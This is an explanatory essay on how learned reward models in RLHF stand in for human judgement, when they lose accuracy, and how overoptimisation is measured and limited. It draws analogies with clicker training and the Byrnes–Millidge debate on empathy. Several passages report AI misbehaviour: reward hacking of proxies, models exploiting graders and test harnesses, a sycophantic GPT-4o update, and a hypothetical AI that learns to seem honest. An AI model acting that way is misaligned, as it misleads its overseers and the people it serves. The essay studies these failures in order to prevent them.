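# How long learned rewards and approval signals stay useful in training

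## What a learned reward is and what it stands in for

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In some tasks the score comes from the task itself, as when a program wins or loses a game. But no rule scores the tact of a reply or the usefulness of a summary, and having a person judge every output of a long training run would cost too much. Developers of language models therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train one model to predict them, and use its predictions to score the outputs of another. This predicted score is called a learned reward.

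A learned reward stands in for a primary signal. In AI training, the primary signal is fresh, careful human judgement or an outcome that somebody has checked, such as whether a program passes its tests. In dog training, it is food. People use the learned reward because it is quick and easy to use, but it can diverge from the primary signal. People disagree about how soon this happens and what effect it has.

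### From comparisons to a score

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train game-playing agents and simulated robots from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied it to the language model GPT-3 in three steps.

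First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, the language model wrote outputs for about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and the researchers used the scores to train the language model. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

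Labellers could simply give marks out of ten. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, argue that an absolute mark takes more effort than an ordering and is more prone to inconsistency, and Christiano and colleagues found the same with their video clips. A comparison is not yet a number that training can use, though. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores, makes the conversion. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

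P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

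Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose the model currently gives A and B their scores of 2 and 1. When a labeller picks A, the fitting procedure widens the gap between the scores by an amount proportional to 0.27, the probability the model had given to B. When a labeller picks B, it narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.73. If people choose A 73 times in 100, these adjustments cancel out and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer A, not how much better A is. A trivial improvement that every labeller notices will score higher than a deep one that half of them miss. In the InstructGPT work, labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons (the match with the example is a coincidence).

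Chaudhari and colleagues assume that behind the labels there is an "oracular reward", a function that would give every possible output the score that people's preferences imply. Nobody has access to this function. Developers have labels for only a minute fraction of possible prompts and outputs, and many different reward models can fit those labels perfectly while scoring everything else differently. After training, a developer can confirm that the policy earns a higher estimated score, but this doesn't show that people would prefer its outputs. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", where a proxy is any measurable signal that training optimises in place of what people want.

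Some learned rewards are based on weaker evidence than careful comparison. An approval signal is a reward based on whether people say they like something, such as through ratings or thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI used such clicks, through a reward model, in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Lambert recounts that the updated model would validate nearly anything a user told it, and that OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

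### How the score changes the policy

Once the reward model exists, training repeats a cycle in which the policy writes an output in response to a prompt, the reward model scores the output, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal parameters. Most RLHF algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which base the adjustment on the advantage, meaning the output's score minus the average score expected for that prompt. If the expected score is 1, an output that scores 2 has an advantage of +1, and the update makes it more likely. An output that scores 0.5 has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely. On an easier prompt, where the policy already averages 2, an output that scores 2 has an advantage of 0, so the update leaves its probability roughly unchanged.

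In many versions of RLHF, the expected score comes from another learned model, the value function, which predicts the score the current policy will end up with, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. The value function learns from prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. If it predicted 1 and the score was 2, the error is +1 and its next prediction for similar text rises somewhat. Algorithms estimate advantage from prediction errors, but they use advantage to update the policy and prediction error to update the value function.

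InstructGPT's training initialised the value function from the reward model. The reward model then stayed fixed, while the value function kept learning throughout the run. The value function learned to predict the reward model's score (less the penalty described next), with no human judgement in the loop.

If the policy simply maximised the score, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, it might exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore typically charges the policy for moving away from where it began. The policy maximises

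average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is an earlier version of the model, often the one produced by the imitation step. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. For a single output, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. If the policy produces an output ten times as often as the reference policy did, the penalty is 2.3β, so with β at 0.1 the output's score drops by 0.23. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, justifies the penalty partly as a way to keep the policy near the range where the reward model is valid.

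β controls how strongly the trained policy favours outputs with higher scores. Chaudhari and colleagues write the policy at convergence as the reference probability of each output multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, outputs A and B had scores of 2 and 1. If the reference policy produced them equally often, then with β at 1 the trained policy produces A about 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the 73% split among people. With β at 0.1 it produces A about 22,000 times as often, so a modest preference becomes near-certainty. The same would happen if the one-point gap were a mistake by the reward model. A large β limits the damage from such mistakes, but it also limits good changes because it holds the policy close to its starting point. When β is low or training is long, the score can keep rising after the outputs have stopped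 improving, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### Learned rewards outside AI

Psychologists studied learned rewards long before anyone built a reward model. One example is the clicker, a small box that dog trainers use to make a sharp sound. The click means nothing to an untrained dog. The trainer clicks and then gives the dog a treat, many times, until the click reliably predicts food. After that, the click by itself strengthens whatever the dog was doing when it sounded. The trainer can also time a click more precisely than a treat, for example to the instant a paw leaves the ground. A conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus, like the click, that strengthens behaviour because it has occurred together with a primary reward, like food. Its continued occurrence together with that reward is called pairing.

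Prediction error gives a simple account of how this works. After pairing, a click lifts the dog's expectation from no treat to one treat. That jump is itself a positive prediction error, and it strengthens the act that came just before. Now let the trainer keep clicking and stop feeding. Each click raises an expectation of 1 that ends in 0, an error of −1 at the start. If the expectation moves a fifth of the way towards the outcome each time, it falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and after ten unpaid clicks to about 0.11. A click that predicts almost nothing no longer surprises the dog, and it has almost nothing left with which to strengthen an act. The decline of a learned response or learned value when the expected reward stops coming is extinction. (Real animals are less tidy than this arithmetic.)

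A reward model is like the clicker used in dog training in one respect: its signal got its meaning from something else, human judgement, as the click got its meaning from treats. But a dog learns something new about clicks each time it hears one without getting a treat, whereas a reward model need not change when its scores are used without further human judgement.

### Frozen signals and signals that keep learning

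A reward model is frozen when its parameters stay fixed while the policy trains, so it gives the same text the same score throughout training. Nothing compares its scores with new human judgements, so it receives no prediction error and cannot unlearn anything, true or false, the way a dog's learned response can be extinguished. It can still score outputs that were not in its training data, which is the reason for building one, since a database of past comparisons would be useless on new text. Those scores may be wrong, and they become less trustworthy as the text becomes less like what the labellers compared.

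A signal that keeps learning can also be applied to unfamiliar outputs, and it can be corrected once those outputs have been judged. Christiano and colleagues built their system this way. As the agent acted, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward predictor was continually refitted to the growing set of comparisons. To test whether the continual updating mattered, the researchers ran a version that used only comparisons from the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to be interwoven with training.

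The test is small, with only three runs averaged for each Atari curve, and a program used the true game score to supply the comparisons in place of people. Using a program helps with the present question, though, because its criterion could not change. The early comparisons remained correct throughout training, but as the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered. So a frozen signal can fail even when the judgements behind it are still correct.

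Training for large language models often falls between the two. The InstructGPT paper notes that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, fitting a new reward model and training again. This process, called iterated RLHF, keeps the reward model fixed within each round and updates it between rounds. For InstructGPT itself, though, most of the comparisons came from models that had only been through the imitation step.

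### Three kinds of loss

"The reward stopped working" can describe three quite different events.

A signal loses accuracy when it no longer ranks outputs as the primary signal would. Preferences drift during and after labelling, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*. For example, if labellers once liked long, thorough answers but have since grown tired of them, a reward model fitted to their old choices will still score long answers highly.

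A signal loses its reinforcing power when it no longer strengthens the behaviour it follows. For example, a dog that has heard a hundred clicks without a treat stops working for the click. The outdated reward model in the previous example still has its reinforcing power, because the training program uses its scores directly in the update, so a wrong score changes the policy just as much as a correct one.

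Loss of the trained behaviour means that the policy, or the animal, stops doing what it learned from the reward. For example, a language model trained through RLHF to admit when it does not know an answer might go back to guessing after its developers train it on something unrelated. The reward model used to train the habit may still be as accurate as before. The behaviour can also outlast the signal, as when a dog trained with a clicker goes on sitting at the kerb for years after its owner has lost the clicker.

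There are three views on how long a learned reward stays useful. The first is that it must stay tied to its source, because without continued pairing it loses its accuracy, its power to reinforce, or both. The second is that a fixed reward model works well enough if developers limit how hard they optimise against it. The third is that trained behaviour can outlast the reward, so what later happens to the signal matters less than it seems. Evidence exists on the main questions that divide these views. Does a reward model become less accurate over time, or only as the policy moves away from the outputs that people judged? Does retraining it on new comparisons restore its accuracy? Can a signal keep reinforcing behaviour once no primary reward backs it? Can users' approval sustain training without a primary signal alongside it? How much of the behaviour remains after the signal ends?

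## The view that a learned reward must stay tied to its source

A dog trained with a clicker works for the click because it expects food afterwards. One school of thought holds that every learned signal likewise gets its value from a primary signal, and that a learner that keeps learning will notice if the primary signal stops. The better it is at predicting reward, the sooner it will notice. On this view, nobody should expect a capable system to keep working for a learned reward once the primary reward no longer follows.

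### How a learned value fades

Let V be the value a learner attaches to a signal, r the reward that follows the signal on a given occasion, and a the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each occasion,

V becomes V + a(r − V)

The term in brackets, r − V, is the prediction error. If the food stops, r is 0 every time, so each update multiplies V by (1 − a). After n unrewarded presentations, the value is (1 − a)^n times what it was at the start. With a = 0.1 and a starting value of 1, that leaves 0.35 after ten presentations and 0.12 after twenty. A higher learning rate speeds up the decline, but the value approaches zero as long as a is above 0.

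If food follows only some of the clicks, the click keeps part of its value. Suppose food worth R follows the click with probability p. On average, each update then changes V by a(pR − V), which is zero when V equals pR, so V settles around pR. If one click in four brings food worth 1, V ends up near 0.25 (with a at 0.1, it typically strays from there by about 0.1). It stays there for as long as the trainer keeps feeding the dog at that rate. On this view, the trainer can skip the treat after some clicks but has to keep giving treats indefinitely for the click to hold its value.

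The passage of time does nothing in this formula. Only unrewarded presentations lower V, so a clicker that spends a year in a drawer comes out with its value intact. (How closely real animals follow the formula is a matter for experiment.)

The formula also shows why accuracy and reinforcing power should be kept distinct. When the treats stop, a value of 1 becomes a false forecast. As the value falls towards zero, the click loses its power because the dog's expectation is becoming more accurate. The click could keep its full power only if the dog went on expecting treats that no longer came.

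### Byrnes on why desires last

Steven Byrnes, of the research organisation Astera, has built a theory of human motivation around this point. He studies "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people across the board and learn as he thinks the brain does, by reinforcement learning that never stops. *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes innate drives from learned desires. Innate drives are circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that send reward signals, for example when a hungry person eats. A desire forms when a concept that was active just before a reward comes to seem good in itself, so that the person wants it.

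Byrnes writes that desires "only persist if they capture a real persistent pattern in the reward function". Otherwise they fail to predict reward and the brain unlearns them. He says that someone who tries a thing they like and finds it wholly unpleasant and embarrassing might try it once more, but probably not ten times. He restricts the claim to continuous learning, as opposed to "train-then-deploy", where learning happens in one phase and then stops for good. He accepts that brains do some train-then-deploy learning, as when a young bird imprints on its parent, but he thinks desires keep updating into adulthood.

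This view makes the human concern for approval hard to explain. A small child has selfish reasons to please its parents, who provide its food. But if the child learned to care about approval only because it led to food, that concern ought to fade once the child grows up and can buy its own food. Byrnes makes this argument about kindness in a discussion under his post *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, but he started driving without a second thought when he was old enough. He also dropped his bedtime, hobbies and religious practices. He asks why people would permanently internalise the value of being nice to their parents when they drop so much else.

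Yet most adults do go on caring what others think of them, often when they have nothing to gain. If desires fade without a reward to back them, something must be backing this one. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes proposes an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. It fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other, and makes it rewarding for one to see that the other seems to feel good. It also fires, more weakly, when someone only imagines what a friend would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day in most people. On his account, a person who saves for three months to buy a car is rewarded immediately with pride, well before getting the car.

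Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how a drive that evolved for encounters with people could reward somebody who is alone. Evolution can build a circuit that detects a big spider in plain view and sends a negative reward, but it can't build one that directly detects a spider you know about but can't see. If the brain generalised only in what it learned from reward, the fear of visible spiders would carry over to hidden ones at first. The brain would then learn that hidden spiders bring no negative reward, and the fear of them would fade. Byrnes therefore proposes that some of the generalising happens earlier, in the system that produces the reward. The thought of the hidden spider then triggers a real negative signal, so there is no error for the brain to learn from, and the fear lasts. He thinks imagined approval works the same way.

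The theory is coherent but nearly unfalsifiable, since it attributes any desire that lasts to an innate reward and any desire that fades to the lack of one. Byrnes calls the proposed brain circuit hypothetical. When a reader of *Social drives 1* suggested experiments on facial expressions, guilt and stage fright, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain any result. The persistence of approval-seeking is therefore weak evidence for the extinction argument, because Byrnes assumes that argument in order to infer the innate drive.

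### His doubts about building it into AI

If human decency rests partly on Approval Reward, an obvious plan is to give an AI the same drive. Byrnes is interested in this plan but doubts nearly every step. He thinks language models already show some approval-seeking behaviour because they learned by imitating people who have the drive, but he doesn't claim to know whether this behaviour will persist in more powerful models. An AI built on reinforcement learning from scratch would have no such drive unless its programmers put it in the reward function, and he says nobody knows how to do that.

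Approval Reward is difficult to reproduce in an AI because it responds to thoughts, while nearly all reward functions in the research literature respond to actions. To copy the human version, programmers would have to find the AI's concepts of human feelings inside its learned model and connect them to its reward. Researchers have only a rough account of the human circuit, and an AI wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. Even if a design worked, developers who used it might lose out to competitors who didn't.

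Byrnes expects that having somebody press a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, though easier, would make the robot want to be noticed following them. This follows from his own principle. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines an AI that wants the approval of a man named Hugh. Every instance of Hugh's approval involves him expressing it, but the AI has not always been honest when he does. Seeming honest is therefore the more dependable pattern, so the desire to seem honest is the one that survives continued learning.

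Tying a learned reward to its source may not keep it reliable, because the tie makes desires track whatever the source actually rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes worries about an AI whose motivations fit the reward function so well that it exploits the function's errors. One remedy he has considered is pausing some of the updates.

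Byrnes is also unsure how much real approval the imagined kind needs behind it. In the 2026 notes, he argues both sides, as a pessimist and as an optimist. The pessimist says private pride can motivate a person for a while, but in the long run they need actual experiences of winning approval and of getting caught, which is why people's behavior deteriorates in isolation or when they hold unchecked power. The optimist suggests finding the mechanism that makes this grounding necessary and adjusting it. In the formula, the pessimist thinks p can be small but not zero. An AI far more powerful than the people around it might never get caught at anything, which would push p very close to zero. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, though "it's not automatic".

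### Millidge's case for empathy by default

Beren Millidge, who writes on neuroscience and AI, argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that concern for others can begin without a special drive for it. A brain has a handful of primary rewards and far too many possible internal states to experience each one. It therefore has to learn a model that predicts reward from its internal state and generalises to states it has never been in.

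A brain that models the world efficiently will represent my pain and your pain in overlapping ways, because they are largely the same kind of event. Millidge estimates that keeping them completely separate would take at least twice the storage and twice the data, since every concept would need one version for oneself and another for everyone else. If the representations are close together, a reward model that learned from my pain will also respond to yours. Millidge calls this misgeneralisation "proto-empathy". It should be stronger towards creatures more like oneself, which fits how people's empathy varies between in-groups and out-groups and between species. He also cites rats that forgo food when getting it would shock another rat, and adds that an AI with a learned reward model might come to care about people in the same way.

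Byrnes replied in the comments with a simple case in which eating chocolate is the only reward. Early in training, the reward model may well predict reward when the learner sees someone else eating chocolate. But the learner gets no chocolate, so the prediction fails and the model learns from the error. Eventually the model should respond only when the learner itself is eating chocolate.

Byrnes expanded the reply in *Against empathy-by-default*. Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up either with a fork, yet no adult likes feta because they like tofu. The world model has to distinguish the two to make useful predictions about them, and the reward model can then learn a different value for each. The same goes for "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu", since only the first feeds me. Byrnes grants that the overlap in meaning between these two thoughts is permanent, because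 both involve the same concept of tofu, but he says the spillover of motivation "doesn't even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime". He does grant that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one.

Neither of them gives numbers, but a toy calculation shows what each gets right. Suppose an agent's reward model scores events by adding two weights, s for "someone is eating chocolate" and m for "it is me". The agent's own eating scores s + m, and someone else's scores s. Both weights start at 0, and after each event the model adjusts every weight that applied by a tenth of the prediction error. If the model is trained only on the agent's own eating, which brings a reward of 1, the two features always occur together, so their weights rise equally and each ends at 0.5. The first time the agent sees somebody else eat, the model predicts a reward of 0.5, as Millidge says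 it would.

That prediction fails, and s drops to 0.45. If the learner then alternates between watching and eating, the spillover falls to 0.26 after ten rounds and about 0.05 after fifty, and continues toward zero. Byrnes is right about the direction, but his estimate of five minutes looks optimistic, at least for a learner this simple. Ordinary extinction would reduce a value from 0.5 to 0.05 in about 22 presentations. The decline here takes more than twice as long because each time the learner eats, the reward restores some credit to the shared feature.

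The calculation also weakens Millidge's argument about the resources required. The model needed only one additional weight, attached to a marker for who was eating, rather than a second concept of chocolate. At worst, this doubles the number of weights in the reward model and leaves the much larger world model unchanged.

Millidge conceded to critics in the comments on his post that the effect would probably disappear under strong optimisation. He described it instead as a "hook", a bit of initial caring that designers could find and strengthen through training. He also observed that people lose much of their empathy with age and experience. Byrnes's argument predicts roughly this, although Byrnes suspected that much of the apparent loss comes from people learning to direct their attention elsewhere.

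### Answers to Byrnes

Yet adults have empathy, as Byrnes acknowledged in the same exchange, so something must stop the errors from training it away.

One commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* suggests there may be no error to learn from, because in a very social species whose young can't look after themselves, other people's well-being really does predict one's own. A child who gives somebody something, even a smile, is more likely to get fed. Byrnes objected that this stops being true of one's parents in adulthood, and that adolescents are notoriously unmoved by their parents' welfare even while they still depend on them. The commenter replied that the argument didn't require a permanent habit, because being nice is still rewarded in almost every environment an adult enters, so the prediction stays correct. By the formula, if kindness is rewarded one time in four, its value settles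 at a quarter of the reward and stays there.

The commenter answers Byrnes well on empathy but concedes his general principle. Concern for others lasts because it continues to be paired with reward. It would presumably fade in someone whose kindness stopped being rewarded. The commenter accepts something close to that, pointing to antisocial behaviour that people learn in abusive childhoods, where being nice did them no good. The answer is less able to explain why people care about strangers they will never meet.

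Alternatively, evolution may have added a small circuit to protect the spillover. In 2023 Byrnes himself favoured a version in which the brain detects that a thought is a simulation of somebody else's feelings and withholds the error signal. Millidge proposed that the brain passes the signal to a region that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, then issues a real reward or punishment accordingly. Under either proposal, empathy requires more than the architecture itself, contrary to the original claim. The remaining disagreement is about how much evolution had to add.

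The hardest case for Byrnes is the cringe. He still flinches when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach, though the punch never lands on him. His explanation for not having unlearned this is that a needless flinch does almost no harm, while failing to flinch could mean serious injury. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it makes sense to tense up every time. A sensible learning algorithm would therefore update only weakly on false alarms.

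That explanation has larger consequences than he draws from it. Suppose a real blow moves the expectation a tenth of the way towards 1, while a false alarm moves it only a thousandth of the way towards 0. With blows following 2% of flashes, the value settles where

0.02 × 0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.98 × 0.001 × V

which gives V ≈ 0.67. A learner that weighted both outcomes equally would settle at 0.02. So a learned value can stay far above what the pairing justifies, permanently, in a learner that never stops learning. Even if the blows cease altogether, the value takes about 690 false alarms to halve. Somebody who sees two such punches a year would need roughly 350 years.

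Byrnes replies that motivation is different from cringing. He estimates that the brain devotes roughly 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging whether to cringe, so it can draw much finer distinctions. He also argues that mistakes about what to want are harmful enough to justify strong updates. He may be right, but he cites no source for the figure. The extinction argument therefore depends on how strongly a learner responds when an expected reward fails to arrive, and a clever learner could have good reasons to respond weakly.

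### What carries over to a frozen reward model

"Reward model" means different things in Millidge's post and in RLHF. Millidge's learnt reward model keeps learning from incoming rewards, and a commenter pointed out that "value function" would be a better name for it. RLHF's value function learns in the same way, but the RLHF reward model supplies the reward. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the innate drives do this.

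During RLHF, extinction occurs in the value function but not in the reward model. If the reward model stops giving high scores after a certain kind of opening sentence, the value function will learn to predict lower reward after such openings. But if people stop liking the outputs that the reward model scores highly, the reward model doesn't change, because its learning rate is zero and an update with a = 0 leaves V the same. Byrnes was right to restrict his claim to continuous learning, which excludes this case.

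A frozen reward model therefore keeps its mistakes along with its reinforcing power. If the toy learner stopped updating just before it first saw somebody else eat, it would score other people's chocolate at 0.5 forever. Byrnes expected this spillover to last five minutes, but freezing makes it permanent, and there's no reason to expect its effects to be good. Similarly, if the accurate answers in the labellers' comparisons also tended to be longer, the reward model may split the credit between accuracy and length, just as the toy learner split it between "chocolate" and "me". It may then go on rewarding length when the policy pads its answers with filler. Padding would then be a real and persistent pattern in the reward, so by Byrnes's own rule, the policy's habit of padding should last as long as training does.

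The argument for keeping a frozen reward model tied to its source is only about accuracy, and extinction can't support it. It requires evidence that the model's scores differ from people's judgements, either because the policy has moved to unfamiliar outputs or because people have changed their minds. Only new labels can reveal the error, and iterated RLHF, the laboratories' version of this view, collects them between rounds of training.

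## The view that a fixed reward model serves if optimisation is limited

Collecting new labels between rounds of training takes time and money. A developer could instead keep the reward model fixed and stop optimising before the policy reaches outputs that the reward model scores very inaccurately. Some scores will still be wrong, so this approach relies on the errors being small near the reference policy, and on the policy making most of its useful gains before it leaves that region.

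### How far a policy can go

Checking this with people would require fresh labels at every stage of many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

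They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n outputs and the one with the highest reward model score is kept, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

On average, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten outputs, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was nearly four times the sponge's and its gold reward was −0.34. (Single prompts are noisy. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold reward was slightly higher than the sponge's.)

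If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the averages fit two curves:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(A − Bd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(A − B log d)

A sets the early gain per unit of distance, and B sets how quickly errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of A and B. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n up to 60,000 (a KL of about 10). It still predicted the gold reward well.

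Here is an invented best-of-n case with A = 1 and B = 0.1:

| d | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Gold reward | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and the whole gain is gone at d = 10. A developer doesn't have to stop exactly at the peak, though, because stopping anywhere between a KL of 16 and 36 keeps at least 96% of the best possible gain.

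Best-of-n sampling would never reach this peak in practice, because a KL of 25 requires about 200 billion samples per prompt. At n = 60,000 the gain is already 2.16, or 86% of the maximum. The number of samples required is itself a limit on optimisation. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also uses about ten times as much KL as best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, according to Lambert's summary, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

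Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Random error in the scores can't explain it. If the proxy score were the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward would rise half as fast as the proxy score and never fall, however far training went.

### What a better reward model buys

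Larger proxies allow more optimisation. In the experiments, B fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. In the invented case, halving B to 0.05 moves the peak to d = 10 and doubles the gain to 5.

More data also helps, once there are more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many helped substantially.

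Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the limit on optimisation should depend on the amount of data. Their theory treats training as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards vary at random. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Once the KL budget exceeds log M, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimisation to use. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

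Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, fitted the peak gold reward closely, but log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. A developer who already has a large set of comparisons would therefore gain little from collecting more of the same kind.

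Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold reward.

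A 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues looks especially favourable to a fixed reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so the more capable policy did not exploit the proxy any faster. But they compared only two sizes, and they warned that their curves might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward. Lambert describes current models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task, so the finding may not apply to them.

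### Ways to limit optimisation, and their costs

Lambert says the KL penalty is the main way to limit optimisation in practice. The penalty holds back good changes as well as bad ones, and Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL, policies trained with it had no higher gold reward than policies trained without it. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, although they suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

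*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects to the KL penalty because maximising a wrong reward over a smaller set of policies is still maximising a wrong reward. It also cites large training runs that succeeded without the penalty. The clearest examples used rule-based rewards, such as checking a final answer, so they are weak evidence about training with a fallible learned reward model.

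In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) suspected that a policy exploiting a reward model often sits on a narrow peak, where a small change in the policy changes the score a lot. They limited optimisation by penalising steep slopes, which steers training towards flatter regions without tying the policy to its starting point. GPT judges preferred the resulting policies to those trained with a KL penalty. The method needs an extra gradient calculation at each update, and it might still lead the policy to a flat region where the reward model is wrong.

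Early stopping requires no extra training, but the developer needs to know when to stop. In one method, which Lambert describes from work at Anthropic, the developer splits the comparisons in half, trains a reward model on each half, and optimises the policy against only one of them. If the policy's score keeps rising on that model but not on the other, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first model. However, each reward model gets only half the training data, and the test misses any mistake that both halves contain.

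*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that early stopping with an automatic detector of reward exploitation produced better outputs on a 7-billion-parameter model than a standard reward model with a KL penalty. However, GPT-4 both judged the outputs and served as the reference for which outputs counted as exploitation.

A developer can make the scores more conservative instead of restricting the policy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three models give one output scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and another output 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The averages are 1.7 and 1.5, so averaging favours the first output because of a single high score. Worst-case scoring uses each output's lowest score, which favours the second output, 1.4 to 1.0. Uncertainty-weighted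 scoring subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first output drops to about 1.28 while the second stays near 1.5.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. When β is very large, the formula gives the plain average, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. A cruder version of the formula gives the variance rule. The first output above scores about 1.39 when β is 1 and 1.08 when β is 0.1. So the less a developer restrains the policy, the more weight the lowest reward model score should get.

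Ensembles need more computation to train or run the extra models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less, such as one shared network with several scoring heads. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar approach to best-of-n sampling, subtracting a penalty that is meant to be small for typical outputs and large for unusual ones.

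These methods are unreliable when all the models in the ensemble make the same mistake. Worst-case scoring, for example, works only if at least one model does not overrate the output. If all of them learned from the same labellers that long answers are good, they will all overrate padding, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the score is reliable.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can backfire. They trained three copies of a model with DPO, holding each more tightly to its reference policy than the last, then trained all three further against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of accumulated exploitation rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the DPO constraint tightened. This is too little evidence to abandon caution. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the later training also rose with the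 DPO constraint, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Heavy-tailed errors

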